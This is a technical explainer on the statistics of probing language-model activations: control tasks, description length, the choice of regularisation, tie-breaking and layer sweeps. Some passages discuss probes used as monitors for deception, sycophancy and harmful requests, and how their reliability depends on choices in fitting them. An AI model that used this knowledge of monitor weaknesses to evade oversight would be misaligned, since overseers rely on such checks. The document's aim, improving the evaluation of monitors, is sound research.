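Researchers who want to interpret a score need some measure of how much the probe could have done by itself. The best-known one comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, and asked whether probes that label each word's part of speech reveal what ELMo represents or simply learn the task. Their procedure has four steps:

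1. Train a probe on the real task, with 45 possible tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often, and give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these random tags and measure its accuracy on the same held-out sentences.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. They call the difference selectivity.

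Nothing about English grammar helps with the random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. It can still do well on held-out sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. This is why Hewitt and Liang randomised by word and not by example. If every single occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out data, and the comparison would say nothing about memorising. (Shuffling labels example by example is useful for a different purpose, the permutation test.)

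A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, which a probe can only memorise. The two probes would have looked interchangeable from their accuracy on the real tags alone.

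Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. The table gives their part-of-speech results in percent, with selectivities computed before rounding.

| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
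| One hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | Default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Rank limits worked best for part of speech. They compress each activation to a few numbers, ten in this case, before the probe predicts a tag. Accuracy on the real task barely fell, which suggests that the usual probes with hundreds of hidden units are far larger than the task requires. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also raised selectivity, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at the right strength, but that strength was not obvious in advance. Dropout, then the most popular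 way to restrain probes, made both MLPs slightly less selective. Stopping training early had little effect.

The results were less clear on a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, every occurrence of a word had to be attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the rule chosen at random once for each distinct word. The one-hidden-layer MLP scored 92.3% on the real task, against 89.0% for the simplest probe, but it scored 93.0% on the control task. Cutting the training data now hurt accuracy on the real task, while early stopping improved the MLPs' selectivity. With strong weight decay, the MLP reached a selectivity of 6.2 at 90.5% accuracy. Simple probes thus seem unable to extract some of the information about grammatical structure in ELMo, and a researcher who insists on high selectivity will miss it.

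Hewitt and Liang used the same development set to pick their recommended settings by hand, according to selectivity, to decide when to stop training, and to report their scores. This can't have inflated the scores much. The development set has about 40,000 words, so the standard error of a 97% accuracy is under 0.1 points if words are treated as independent. They tried 21 settings per probe for part of speech. If all 21 were equally good, picking the best would overstate selectivity by about 0.4 points, compared with the 12-point improvement they found for the one-hidden-layer MLP. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran the default two-hidden-layer probe and scored it on the separate test set. Its accuracy on the real task was 97.5% there, slightly higher than the 97.3% on the development set.

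### Two replies to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task needs no learned weights. It looks up each word's tag in the training data and guesses the most common tag for words it hasn't seen. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise poorly. Knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, especially of its words, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

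Their alternative starts from what they think probing should measure, the mutual information between the activation R and the label T. This is the uncertainty about the label, H(T), minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known, H(T|R). Researchers can't compute H(T|R) directly, but any probe gives an upper bound on it, namely the probe's cross-entropy H_q(T|R), its average penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. Hence

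I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. On this view, no probe is too flexible, and researchers should use the best one they can train.

Selecting the probe on test data would invalidate this argument, because it makes the estimate of H_q too low on average, so the supposed lower bound can exceed the true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues avoided this by training 50 MLPs with random settings for each estimate, choosing one by its validation cross-entropy, and only then measuring its test cross-entropy.

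Pimentel and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption, that a network's activations for a sentence hold exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. Most researchers care about how easily a probe, or a later layer, can extract the information, but the paper leaves defining this to others. Its own experiments show that ease of extraction matters. The language model BERT's activations, which reflect context, in theory hold at least as much information about part of speech as fixed word vectors do, but the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages because even the best of 50 probes couldn't extract all the information.

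Someone building a detector wants the most accurate probe and has no reason to care whether it memorises, provided it works on new data. To claim that a network represents truth in an accessible form, though, a researcher has to show that the probe's accuracy comes mainly from the network's representation and not from the probe's own ability to fit the labels.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a more technical objection to control tasks. These tasks assume that random labels can't be in the network, so control accuracy measures the probe alone. If so, control accuracy should stay the same when the network changes. They tested this with the language model GPT-2 and a copy whose weights they had reset at random. An MLP's control accuracy dropped from 69.6% on the trained network to 45.7% on the random one, and that of logistic regression dropped from 48.8%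 to 35.8%.

The likely reason is that a control task requires the probe to identify words, which is easier from some activations than from others. Hewitt and Liang gave the same explanation when they compared ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity is best understood as a property of the probe and the activations together. It is a reasonable way to compare two probes on the same layer, as in the table above, but a much less reliable way to compare layers or networks, because a rise in selectivity may only mean that word identity has become harder to read.

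### Description length

Voita and Titov propose penalizing a probe for its capacity instead of limiting that capacity. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations of the 800 training statements, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without compression, 800 true-or-false labels take 800 bits. A probe that predicts the labels can shorten the message. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1.

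Bob also needs the probe, and he can get it in two ways. With the variational code, Alice sends the weights along with the labels, and weights that need high precision take more bits. With the online code, she never sends any weights. She sends the first 50 labels plainly, both of them fit the same probe to those 50 statements, and she uses it to encode the next 50 labels. Then they refit on all 100 statements, she encodes the next 100 labels, and so on. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and most labels take few bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels, Alice needs nearly as many bits as sending them plainly for a long time, even if the last probe is accurate.

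Description length was shorter for real part-of-speech tags than for random ones, even where probes were more accurate on the random tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, the two-hidden-layer probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random tags, so its selectivity was negative. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's next layer up, it left 55 and 35 units in the inputs to the last two weight layers for the real task, against 272 and 260 for the control task.

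Description length was also more stable across random seeds. The probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and on the second with another (97.48% to 97.38%). By description length, the first layer was clearly better for every seed, although the second had scored better on selectivity. Selectivity penalises the ability to memorise words, while description length penalises the effort of learning the real task, so researchers have to decide which of these their claim is about.

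Probes compared by description length still need separate test data. The shortest of 960 codes is also short partly by luck, but coding theory offers a correction. If the sender picks the configuration after looking at the labels, the message must also identify that configuration to the receiver, which takes log₂ 960, or about 10 bits. For purely random labels, the chance that any one code saves at least k bits is at most 2^−k, so the chance that the best of 960 does is at most 960 × 2^−k. Counting these extra bits in the code length cancels the factor of 960. They make little difference to a saving of several hundred bits, but they wipe out a saving of five. The correction supports the claim that a pattern exists, but it doesn't measure how often the probe will be wrong in use.

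### Control probes and multilayer probes since 2025

Recent studies still use control tasks and adapt them to their own data. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) keeps the original design, giving each word form a random label, and computes selectivity at every layer for a linear probe and for an MLP with 64 hidden units. It interprets lower selectivity for the MLP as a sign that the added capacity captures spurious correlations. Given what Li and colleagues found, part of that difference could also come from how easily a probe can read word identity at each layer.

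Assigning random labels by word doesn't suit a study whose examples are whole statements, because each statement may occur only once. Researchers then need another recurring feature that a probe could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used position in a model's written-out reasoning. They took activations from that reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from each activation whether the run would give the right answer. Activations from early positions lead to right answers more often than those from late positions, so a probe could score well just by identifying an activation's position.

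One study trained two kinds of control probe. The first predicted a random label assigned to each position. The second predicted the real labels after they were shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the control probes. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. On one task, judging causes, the probe for a second model had an AUROC of only 0.524, and its selectivity against the random position labels was slightly negative.

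Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each control probe with the penalty they had chosen for the real probe, and they did not use the scoring data to choose it. Reusing the penalty keeps the capacity of the two probes the same, which is the point of the comparison, but it also gives the real probe a small advantage because the penalty suits its task and may not suit the control task. Finding the best score a probe could get from position alone would require tuning the control probe separately.

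Many recent studies check a simpler matter, whether an MLP does better than logistic regression, the usual linear probe. The differences are mostly small:

- *MedProb* (2026) probed models that answer questions about medical images. An MLP changed average accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% on one model and from 81.4% to 81.6% on another. Its macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, fell on both, by 4.8 and 11.0 points.
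- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a mean gain of 0.037 AUROC from an MLP when predicting whether medical answers are true. In only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style did the confidence intervals fail to overlap.
- In the lie-detection study by Goyal and colleagues, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 AUROC when there were 3,000 training transcripts.
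- *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports higher accuracy with nonlinear probes, but the same ranking of models and the same rise and fall across layers.

Gains of 0.02 to 0.04 are about as large as the inflation that extra tries can produce on a small test set, so they are hard to interpret unless both kinds of probe were tuned equally. Both probes also need the same inputs. In the GPT-2 study, the MLP scored 94.0% on real part-of-speech tags and logistic regression scored 89.6%, but Li and colleagues gave the MLP a learned mixture of all layers and logistic regression only the last one. Some of the 4.4-point gap may be due to this difference in layers.

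A baseline needs to be tested with the same probes as the activations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represents spatial relations in a nonlinear form. An MLP outperformed a linear probe on the early layers, scoring up to 0.214. But the same MLP scored 0.218 on a plain list of the words in each caption, so its gain was not evidence of anything CLIP had computed. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on that word list, so more capacity made the probe worse there, even though an MLP can in principle represent everything a linear probe can.

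Cover's theorem helps explain why extra layers add so little. With fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear probe can already fit every training label, so an MLP can't improve the fit. It can only give a different solution among the many that fit equally well, and a linear probe's weight penalty already influences which one training produces.

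## Logistic regression, linear SVM and the strength of regularisation

With 800 training statements and 4,096 weights, many different linear probes classify every training statement correctly. For each layer and pooling method, the example grid has ten ways to choose one, since it combines two classifier families, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), with five values of C. The two families can produce nearly the same probe. Papers often report which family did better, but a gap between them often comes from the penalty, the scale of the activations or the software.

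### The two objectives

Let y_i be +1 for a true training statement and −1 for a false one, and let s_i = w·h_i + b be its probe score. The product m_i = y_i s_i is the statement's margin. It is positive if the probe classifies the statement correctly, and it grows as the statement moves further from the boundary. Logistic regression minimises

½‖w‖² + C × Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i))

and the linear SVM minimises

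½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)

The first term is the penalty, half the squared length of the weight vector. The second is C times the loss summed over the training statements. Logistic regression and the linear SVM differ only in the loss, and the SVM uses the hinge loss.

Both classifiers separate the classes with a flat surface, so any boundary available to one is available to the other. Their losses are also similar, and both grow steadily as a mistake gets worse. A statement with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.13 in logistic regression and 3 in the SVM. The losses differ mainly on correctly classified statements, where the SVM's hinge loss is exactly zero from a margin of 1 upwards, while the logistic loss is still 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Because the losses are so similar, Zhu and Hastie expected the two methods to classify about equally well. They pointed out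 that logistic regression also estimates the probability of each label, while the SVM only estimates which label is likelier.

### From the class means to the widest margin

At the minimum of either objective, the weights satisfy

w = C × Σ g_i y_i h_i

where g_i is the steepness of the loss at margin m_i. The probe's direction is thus a weighted sum of the training activations, with a plus sign for true statements and a minus sign for false ones. In the SVM, g_i is 1 for margins below 1 and 0 for margins above it. In logistic regression it is 1/(1 + exp(m_i)), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0.

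A very small C makes w tiny. With balanced classes, every margin in the SVM is then below 1, so every g_i equals 1. In logistic regression every margin is close to zero, so every g_i is close to ½. All the statements therefore count equally in the sum, and both probes point in the direction of the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones.

*The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (Hastie, Rosset and colleagues, 2004) computes the SVM solution for every value of C. With balanced classes, the direction does not change as C rises from zero until the first training examples reach a margin of 1. With unbalanced classes, logistic regression still tends to the class-mean difference if b is not penalised, because b shifts until both classes have the same total weight. The SVM can only equalise the totals by giving some examples of the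 larger class less weight than others, so its direction may differ.

A very large C makes the penalty negligible. If the training data are separable, logistic regression can then keep lowering its loss by lengthening w, and the direction whose smallest margin is largest eventually gives the lowest loss. Suppose two directions both separate the 800 statements, and at unit length their smallest margins are 0.3 and 0.2. At length t, the total loss is at most 800 × exp(−0.3t) for the first direction and at least about exp(−0.2t) for the second, so the first must have the lower loss once t exceeds 67. In the limit, the probe takes the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the logistic, hinge and squared hinge losses all lead to this direction as the penalty vanishes.

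An example with two-dimensional activations shows both limits. Put the true statements at (1, 0) and (1, 4) and the false ones at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the class-mean difference gives the second number twice the weight of the first. The maximum-margin direction gives the second number no weight, because the first number alone keeps the classes as far apart as possible. Both directions classify all four statements correctly. This table gives the second weight divided by the first, for the five values of C in the example grid:

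| C | Linear SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.30 |

A new statement at (1, −1) gets a positive score only if this ratio is below 1. At C = 0.1, the SVM classifies it as true and logistic regression classifies it as false. Comparing the families only at that setting would show a difference, but logistic regression at C = 1 is close to the SVM at C = 0.1. The families differ here mainly in how fast they move from one limit to the other as C changes.

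The SVM also reaches its limit at a finite C, which is 0.5 in this example, so C = 1 and C = 10 give the same probe and including both in a search adds nothing. Logistic regression approaches the limit as C increases, without reaching it.

The maximum-margin direction can also appear without any penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent fits unpenalised logistic regression to separable data, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin one. For almost every dataset, the distance to that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total. The loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/t, and may appear to have converged long before the direction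 has. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

Neither limit is the best choice in general. In a talk on the regularisation path, Hastie (2004) showed that the least regularised SVM was not the most accurate on a dataset of 144 tumour samples with 16,000 gene measurements each. Rosset and colleagues left open whether maximum-margin classifiers predict well. Statistical intuition and some experiments favoured a heavier penalty, but in many cases the maximum-margin solution did reasonably well.

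### When the families really differ

Logistic regression and the linear SVM can still differ at large C when the classes overlap in the training data, which usually requires more examples than dimensions. As C grows, logistic regression approaches its unpenalised fit, which depends on every example. The SVM approaches the boundary with the smallest total hinge loss, which examples well beyond the margin don't affect.

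Wrong labels can also make the two methods' results differ, depending on which SVM the researcher uses. A mislabelled statement with a margin of −3 has a g_i of 1 under the hinge loss and 0.95 under the logistic loss, so it affects both probes about equally. Under the squared hinge loss its g_i is 8, and it keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. Scikit-learn's *LinearSVC* uses the squared hinge loss by default, so a paper's "linear SVM" may be much more sensitive to label errors than the textbook version, which uses the ordinary hinge loss.

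A need for probabilities also favours logistic regression. An operator who wants a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of harm can start from its estimates, whereas SVM scores must first be converted to probabilities. Whether the scores are probabilities doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on their order.

### What a value of C means

C multiplies the summed loss, so the same C means a lighter penalty on a larger training set. Dividing the objective by Cn, where n is the number of training statements, gives the average loss plus α‖w‖², with α = 1/(2Cn). At C = 1, α is 0.005 for 100 statements and 0.0005 for 1,000. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) sums the loss and uses a fixed penalty equivalent to C = 1, while *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) averages the loss and tunes α on development data. If a paper reports a penalty of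 ½λ‖w‖² with λ = 10 and 800 training statements, C is 0.1 if the loss is a sum and 0.000125 if it is an average.

scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* points out that cross-validation chooses C on smaller training sets than the final fit uses. For the example group this hardly matters. It would choose C on 800 statements and refit on 1,000, a change of a quarter in Cn, while neighbouring values in its grid differ tenfold. The effect is much larger in a study of how accuracy grows with training data. Going from 200 to 4,000 examples at a fixed C makes the penalty twenty times lighter relative to the average loss, and some of the apparent benefit of more data could come from that.

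Rescaling the activations changes the penalty too. If every activation becomes ten times as long, weights one tenth as large give the same scores, so the penalty term falls to one hundredth of its size, which has the same effect as multiplying C by 100. A search that uses the same C for every layer's raw activations therefore penalises layers with small activations more heavily than layers with large ones. Similarly, within a layer, a dimension that varies a lot needs only a small weight, so using it adds little to the penalty.

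Most researchers deal with this by standardising each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, calls this step essential because probe accuracy otherwise reflects the scale of the activations more than how decodable the answer is. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) instead divided each activation by its own length. These conventions put C on very different scales. A standardised activation with 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64, so C = 1 on activations of length 1 corresponds roughly to C = 0.00024 on standardised ones.

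Some software penalises the constant b. LinearSVC does so by default, according to Debian's copy of the scikit-learn user guide. Soudry and colleagues explain that a common way to include b is to add a feature that always equals 1, which makes b an ordinary weight and adds b² to the penalty. The solution then differs from the usual maximum-margin one. The penalty makes little difference for balanced classes and standardised activations, where b is near zero, but on raw activations far from the origin it can tilt the boundary as well as shift it.

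The solver may also stop before it reaches the minimum. LinearSVC stops after 1,000 iterations by default, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* set the same limit for its logistic regression. At a large C on separable data, where the direction may still be changing, stopping early acts as an extra penalty that the reported C doesn't include.

Logistic regression and linear SVMs aren't comparable just because they use the same C. When C is very small, the SVM's weight vector is twice as long as that of logistic regression at the same C, or four times as long with the squared hinge loss. The directions of the two vectors also change at different rates as C grows. In the two-dimensional example, the SVM's vector still points exactly along the class-mean difference at C = 0.01, while that of logistic regression has begun to move away from it. At C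 = 0.1, however, the SVM's vector is closer to the maximum-margin direction than that of logistic regression. A fair comparison requires tuning C separately for each family, over a range wide enough that the best value isn't at either end.

### Probes built from the class means

Some researchers skip the fitting and use a difference-of-means, or "mass-mean", probe. It scores an activation by projecting it onto the mean of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones, and it has no C to tune. Von Rütte and colleagues note that this is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis if activations vary equally in all directions around their class mean.

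*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* compares a difference-of-means probe with penalised logistic regression on the same layer, to isolate whether the penalty helps or hinders. It describes the difference-of-means probe as having no regularisation. The probe is computed without a penalty, but its direction is the one that logistic regression approaches as the penalty grows without limit. If logistic regression does better on the same standardised activations, the result suggests that a lighter penalty helps, but it doesn't show that having a penalty does.

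*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares logistic regression with a linear SVM for detecting deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Logistic regression used a fixed penalty of λ = 10. The table gives AUROCs on held-out examples from the training source and on examples from other sources.

| Behaviour and pooling | Same source, difference of means | Same source, logistic regression | Other sources, difference of means | Other sources, logistic regression |
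|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, last token | 0.948 | 0.996 | 0.696 | 0.571 |
| Deception, mean | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| High stakes, last token | 0.885 | 0.968 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| High stakes, mean | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy, last token | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.847 |
| Sycophancy, mean | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.802 | 0.825 |

On the same source, logistic regression was clearly better in four comparisons and about equal in the other two. On other sources, it was better by 0.02 to 0.04 with mean pooling. With the last token it was never better, and for deception it was worse by 0.125. Someone who reported only one pooling method could therefore reach either conclusion about which probe transfers better, depending on the method they chose.

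The study fixed the penalty in advance and chose each layer by cross-validation on training data, so selection on test data can't explain these differences. It chose the layers using a difference-of-means probe, which gives that method a slight advantage, as acknowledged in the paper. The comparison also changes the preprocessing along with the method, since logistic regression used standardised activations and the difference of means used raw ones. Standardising changes a difference-of-means probe by dividing each of its weights on the raw activations by the variance of that dimension, so dimensions that vary a lot count for less.

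### When every C scores the same

Researchers normally use validation data to choose C. This can fail on easily separated data, because every value of C gets a nearly perfect score and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) trained probes on 15 language models to recognise harmful requests. The probes read activations at either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the fixed template text before the model's reply. Each probe was a logistic regression on the standardised activations of one layer. The study chose the layer and the regularisation parameter C by AUROC, using five-fold cross-validation on the training data.

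With 100 training examples per class, every value of C gave a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. If each fold holds 20 examples of each class, it contains 400 harmful-harmless pairs, and one misordered pair lowers the five-fold average by only 0.0005. Mishra and colleagues treated scores within 0.001 of each other as tied. They broke ties by choosing the lowest cross-validated log-loss (the average logistic loss on held-out folds), then the largest C, then the middle layer.

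A simpler rule, which takes the first configuration that reaches the maximum, selected the smallest C in the grid. At that C, the probe's direction was almost identical to the difference between the class means, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to 1.000.

They tested both versions on 2,248 requests, reworded to make harmful ones look harmless and vice versa. For each model, they set the threshold so that the probe flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. They also measured how closely the probe's score followed that model's decisions to refuse. This coupling is 0 for a score that is the same for every model, and it was 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. The table gives medians over models.

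| Position | Tie-break | Harmful requests caught | Coupling to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template token | Log-loss, then largest C | 40.3% | 0.250 |
| Template token | First maximum | 47.9% | 0.443 |
| Instruction token | Log-loss, then largest C | 26.1% | 0.094 |
| Instruction token | First maximum | 24.8% | 0.095 |

At the template token, the tie-break made a 7.6-percentage-point difference to the share of harmful requests the probe caught. The number of models in which the probe clearly beat the model's own refusals rose from 8 to 12, and the number in which it clearly did worse fell from 2 to 0. At the instruction token, the tie-break had little effect.

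The change in coupling matters more for the study's question, which was whether a probe can check a model independently of the model's own behaviour. With the first-maximum rule, the probe was about as closely coupled to refusal as a direction designed to capture refusal, which had a coupling of 0.437. The probe's coupling was much weaker with the other rule. Cross-validation couldn't distinguish the two probes because both were nearly perfect on requests like those in the training data.

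Some of the difference may come from the layer, which the tie-break also chose. The size of the training set also matters. In a separate analysis with 100 examples per class, the cosine between the learned direction and the class-mean difference was 0.975 at the instruction token and 0.937 at the template token. With 2,000 per class, it was 0.32 and 0.21. At that size, the learned direction had an AUROC of 0.806 on the reworded requests at the instruction token, compared with 0.741 for the class-mean difference. The penalty can therefore have a larger effect when there is more data, and ties are less likely to hide that effect if the extra data include harder cases.

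The first-maximum rule is easy to apply by accident. A scikit-learn test, in the copy distributed by Debian, checks that grid search picks the smallest parameter value when scores tie. A researcher who lists the values of C in ascending order and gets exact ties will therefore select the heaviest of the tied penalties. Breaking ties by log-loss tends to favour light penalties instead. When a probe classifies every held-out example correctly, scaling up its weights without moving the decision boundary lowers the log-loss.

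Mishra and colleagues kept the log-loss rule for their main results, although the probe caught more harmful requests at the template token under the other rule, and they reported the results from that rule as a sensitivity check. If they had picked the rule with the better test result, they could still have written that they chose C by five-fold cross-validation, and readers could not have detected the selection.

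### Trying both and reporting the better

Suppose the example group fixes the layer, the pooling method and C in advance, fits both families, and reports whichever scores higher on the 200 test statements. If the two probes have the same true accuracy and disagree on four statements, the higher-scoring one gets on average 0.75 more statements right than would be expected from its true accuracy, which inflates the reported accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. If they disagree on 20 statements, the inflation is 0.9 points. These inflations are small, but so are the gaps that papers report between families. Even with four disagreements, the scores of two equally good probes differ by 0.75 points on average.

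Adding the SVM to a full search increases selection optimism only slightly, because the search is already large. Without the SVM, the grid would still have 480 configurations. For equally good probes with 75% accuracy, removing the SVM would lower the optimism from 9.9 to 9.3 points if the scores are independent, and from 3.1 to 2.9 points if their correlation is 0.9.

Uneven tuning distorts a comparison between logistic regression and linear SVMs more than even tuning does. If a study reports the best test score from five values of C for one family but runs the other only at its default, the first gains an advantage of up to 3.6 points when the scores are independent and up to 1.1 points when their correlation is 0.9. The actual advantage may be smaller, because neighbouring values of C often give almost the same probe.

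Published comparisons on language-model activations don't settle which family is better. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tested logistic regression, a linear SVM, a difference-of-means probe and a multilayer perceptron on true and false statements. Logistic regression and the SVM were the most accurate, the difference of means did reasonably well, and the multilayer perceptron was weaker. We would expect the first two to perform similarly, given their shared limits. The study used an 80–20 train–test split and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Ranking the four probes by their peaks means comparing their best test scores, which is too weak a basis for separating two nearly equal methods.

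von Rütte and colleagues compared logistic regression, difference-of-means probes and a method based on principal components, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. They used four language models and five concepts, including truthfulness and humour. Each concept had 512 examples, split 75–25 into training and test data, with no validation set. Logistic regression did best overall. For appropriateness, it reached about 90% in the late layers of one model and 85% in another.

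To compare models and concepts, they reported both the highest test accuracy of any layer and the average over all layers. Reporting the highest means choosing the layer on test data. With 128 test examples and a true accuracy of 85%, the best of 32 equally good layers would score 6.5 points too high if the layers' scores were independent, and 2.1 points too high at a correlation of 0.9. The actual inflation was probably lower because they scored up to 16 tokens per example, which makes each accuracy somewhat more precise. The average doesn't have this bias, so it is safer for comparing models, but it measures how widely a concept is readable across the network rather than how well the best layer represents it.

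## Choosing the layer and the pooling method

Von Rütte and colleagues reported the highest accuracy of any layer and the average over all layers. Both figures come from a layer sweep, in which researchers fit the same kind of probe at every layer of a network, or at evenly spaced layers, and plot the score against depth. The curve shows where a property is easiest to read. Many researchers also use it to pick the layer for their final probe, and the reported score then depends on which data they used to pick it. Choosing a pooling method raises the same problem.

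### Why neighbouring layers score alike

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not compute its activation from scratch. It adds a vector to the activation it receives:

h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + u⁽ˡ⁾

If the added vector u is small compared with h, a direction that separates true statements from false ones at layer 12 will still separate them at layer 13. The two probes also share training labels and test statements. They tend to misclassify the same statements, so a test set that happens to raise one probe's accuracy also raises the other's.

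The correlation between layers' scores falls with distance. Suppose it is 0.95 for adjacent layers and is multiplied by 0.95 with each further step. Layers ten steps apart then have a correlation of 0.60, and the first and last of 32 layers have a correlation of only 0.20. A single value of ρ for a whole sweep is therefore a simplification. Alternatively, suppose the 32 layers form eight blocks of four, with identical scores inside a block and independent scores between blocks. The sweep then amounts to 8 tries, which lowers the optimism from 6.3 to 4.4 percentage points for 200 test statements and 75% accuracy. Probing only every fourth layer would save computing time but leave the optimism at 4.4 points.

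Some sweeps can't rank the layers because the task is too easy. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured how far apart two demographic groups lie in a model's activations when every sentence names the group explicitly. If both groups' activations are normally distributed with the same spread, the best possible AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the group means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The measured distances ranged from about 8 to 40. The formula gives an AUROC of 1.000 throughout that range, so a layer with five times the separation of another would score no higher.

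### The EEG study

The most detailed measurement of how layer selection affects probe scores comes from brain recordings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, examined six networks trained on large collections of electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are voltages measured on the scalp. Five were public models, and the paper's authors built the sixth.

The project began with a layer sweep that worked as intended. The researchers' own model did badly at telling which movement a person was imagining. A probe on its output layer had an AUROC of 0.507, hardly better than guessing, while logistic regression on signal strength in five frequency bands reached 0.741. Probing every internal stage showed that an early stage still reached 0.708 and that later stages lost the signal. The researchers then examined the early stages more closely and found a programming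 error in the input filters, which removed most of the frequencies they were meant to pass. The sweep had shown where the model lost information, though not why, and the researchers then applied the same probes to the other five models.

At each stage, the authors averaged the activations over all tokens, standardised them with the training data's means and spreads, and fitted a logistic regression with C fixed at 1. The stage was the only thing left to choose. Write M_s for the score at stage s, either AUROC or accuracy. The study defines

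- the chosen stage ŝ as the one with the highest M_s on validation data,
- the reported score as the test value of M at ŝ,
- the gap G as the test score at ŝ minus the test score at the output stage,
- the selection penalty π as the highest test score at any stage minus the test score at ŝ.

"Selection penalty" is another name for the oracle gap. The authors computed it for 36 cells, one for each combination of the six models, three datasets, and trained or random weights. They left out two other datasets because most of the models had seen related recordings during training.

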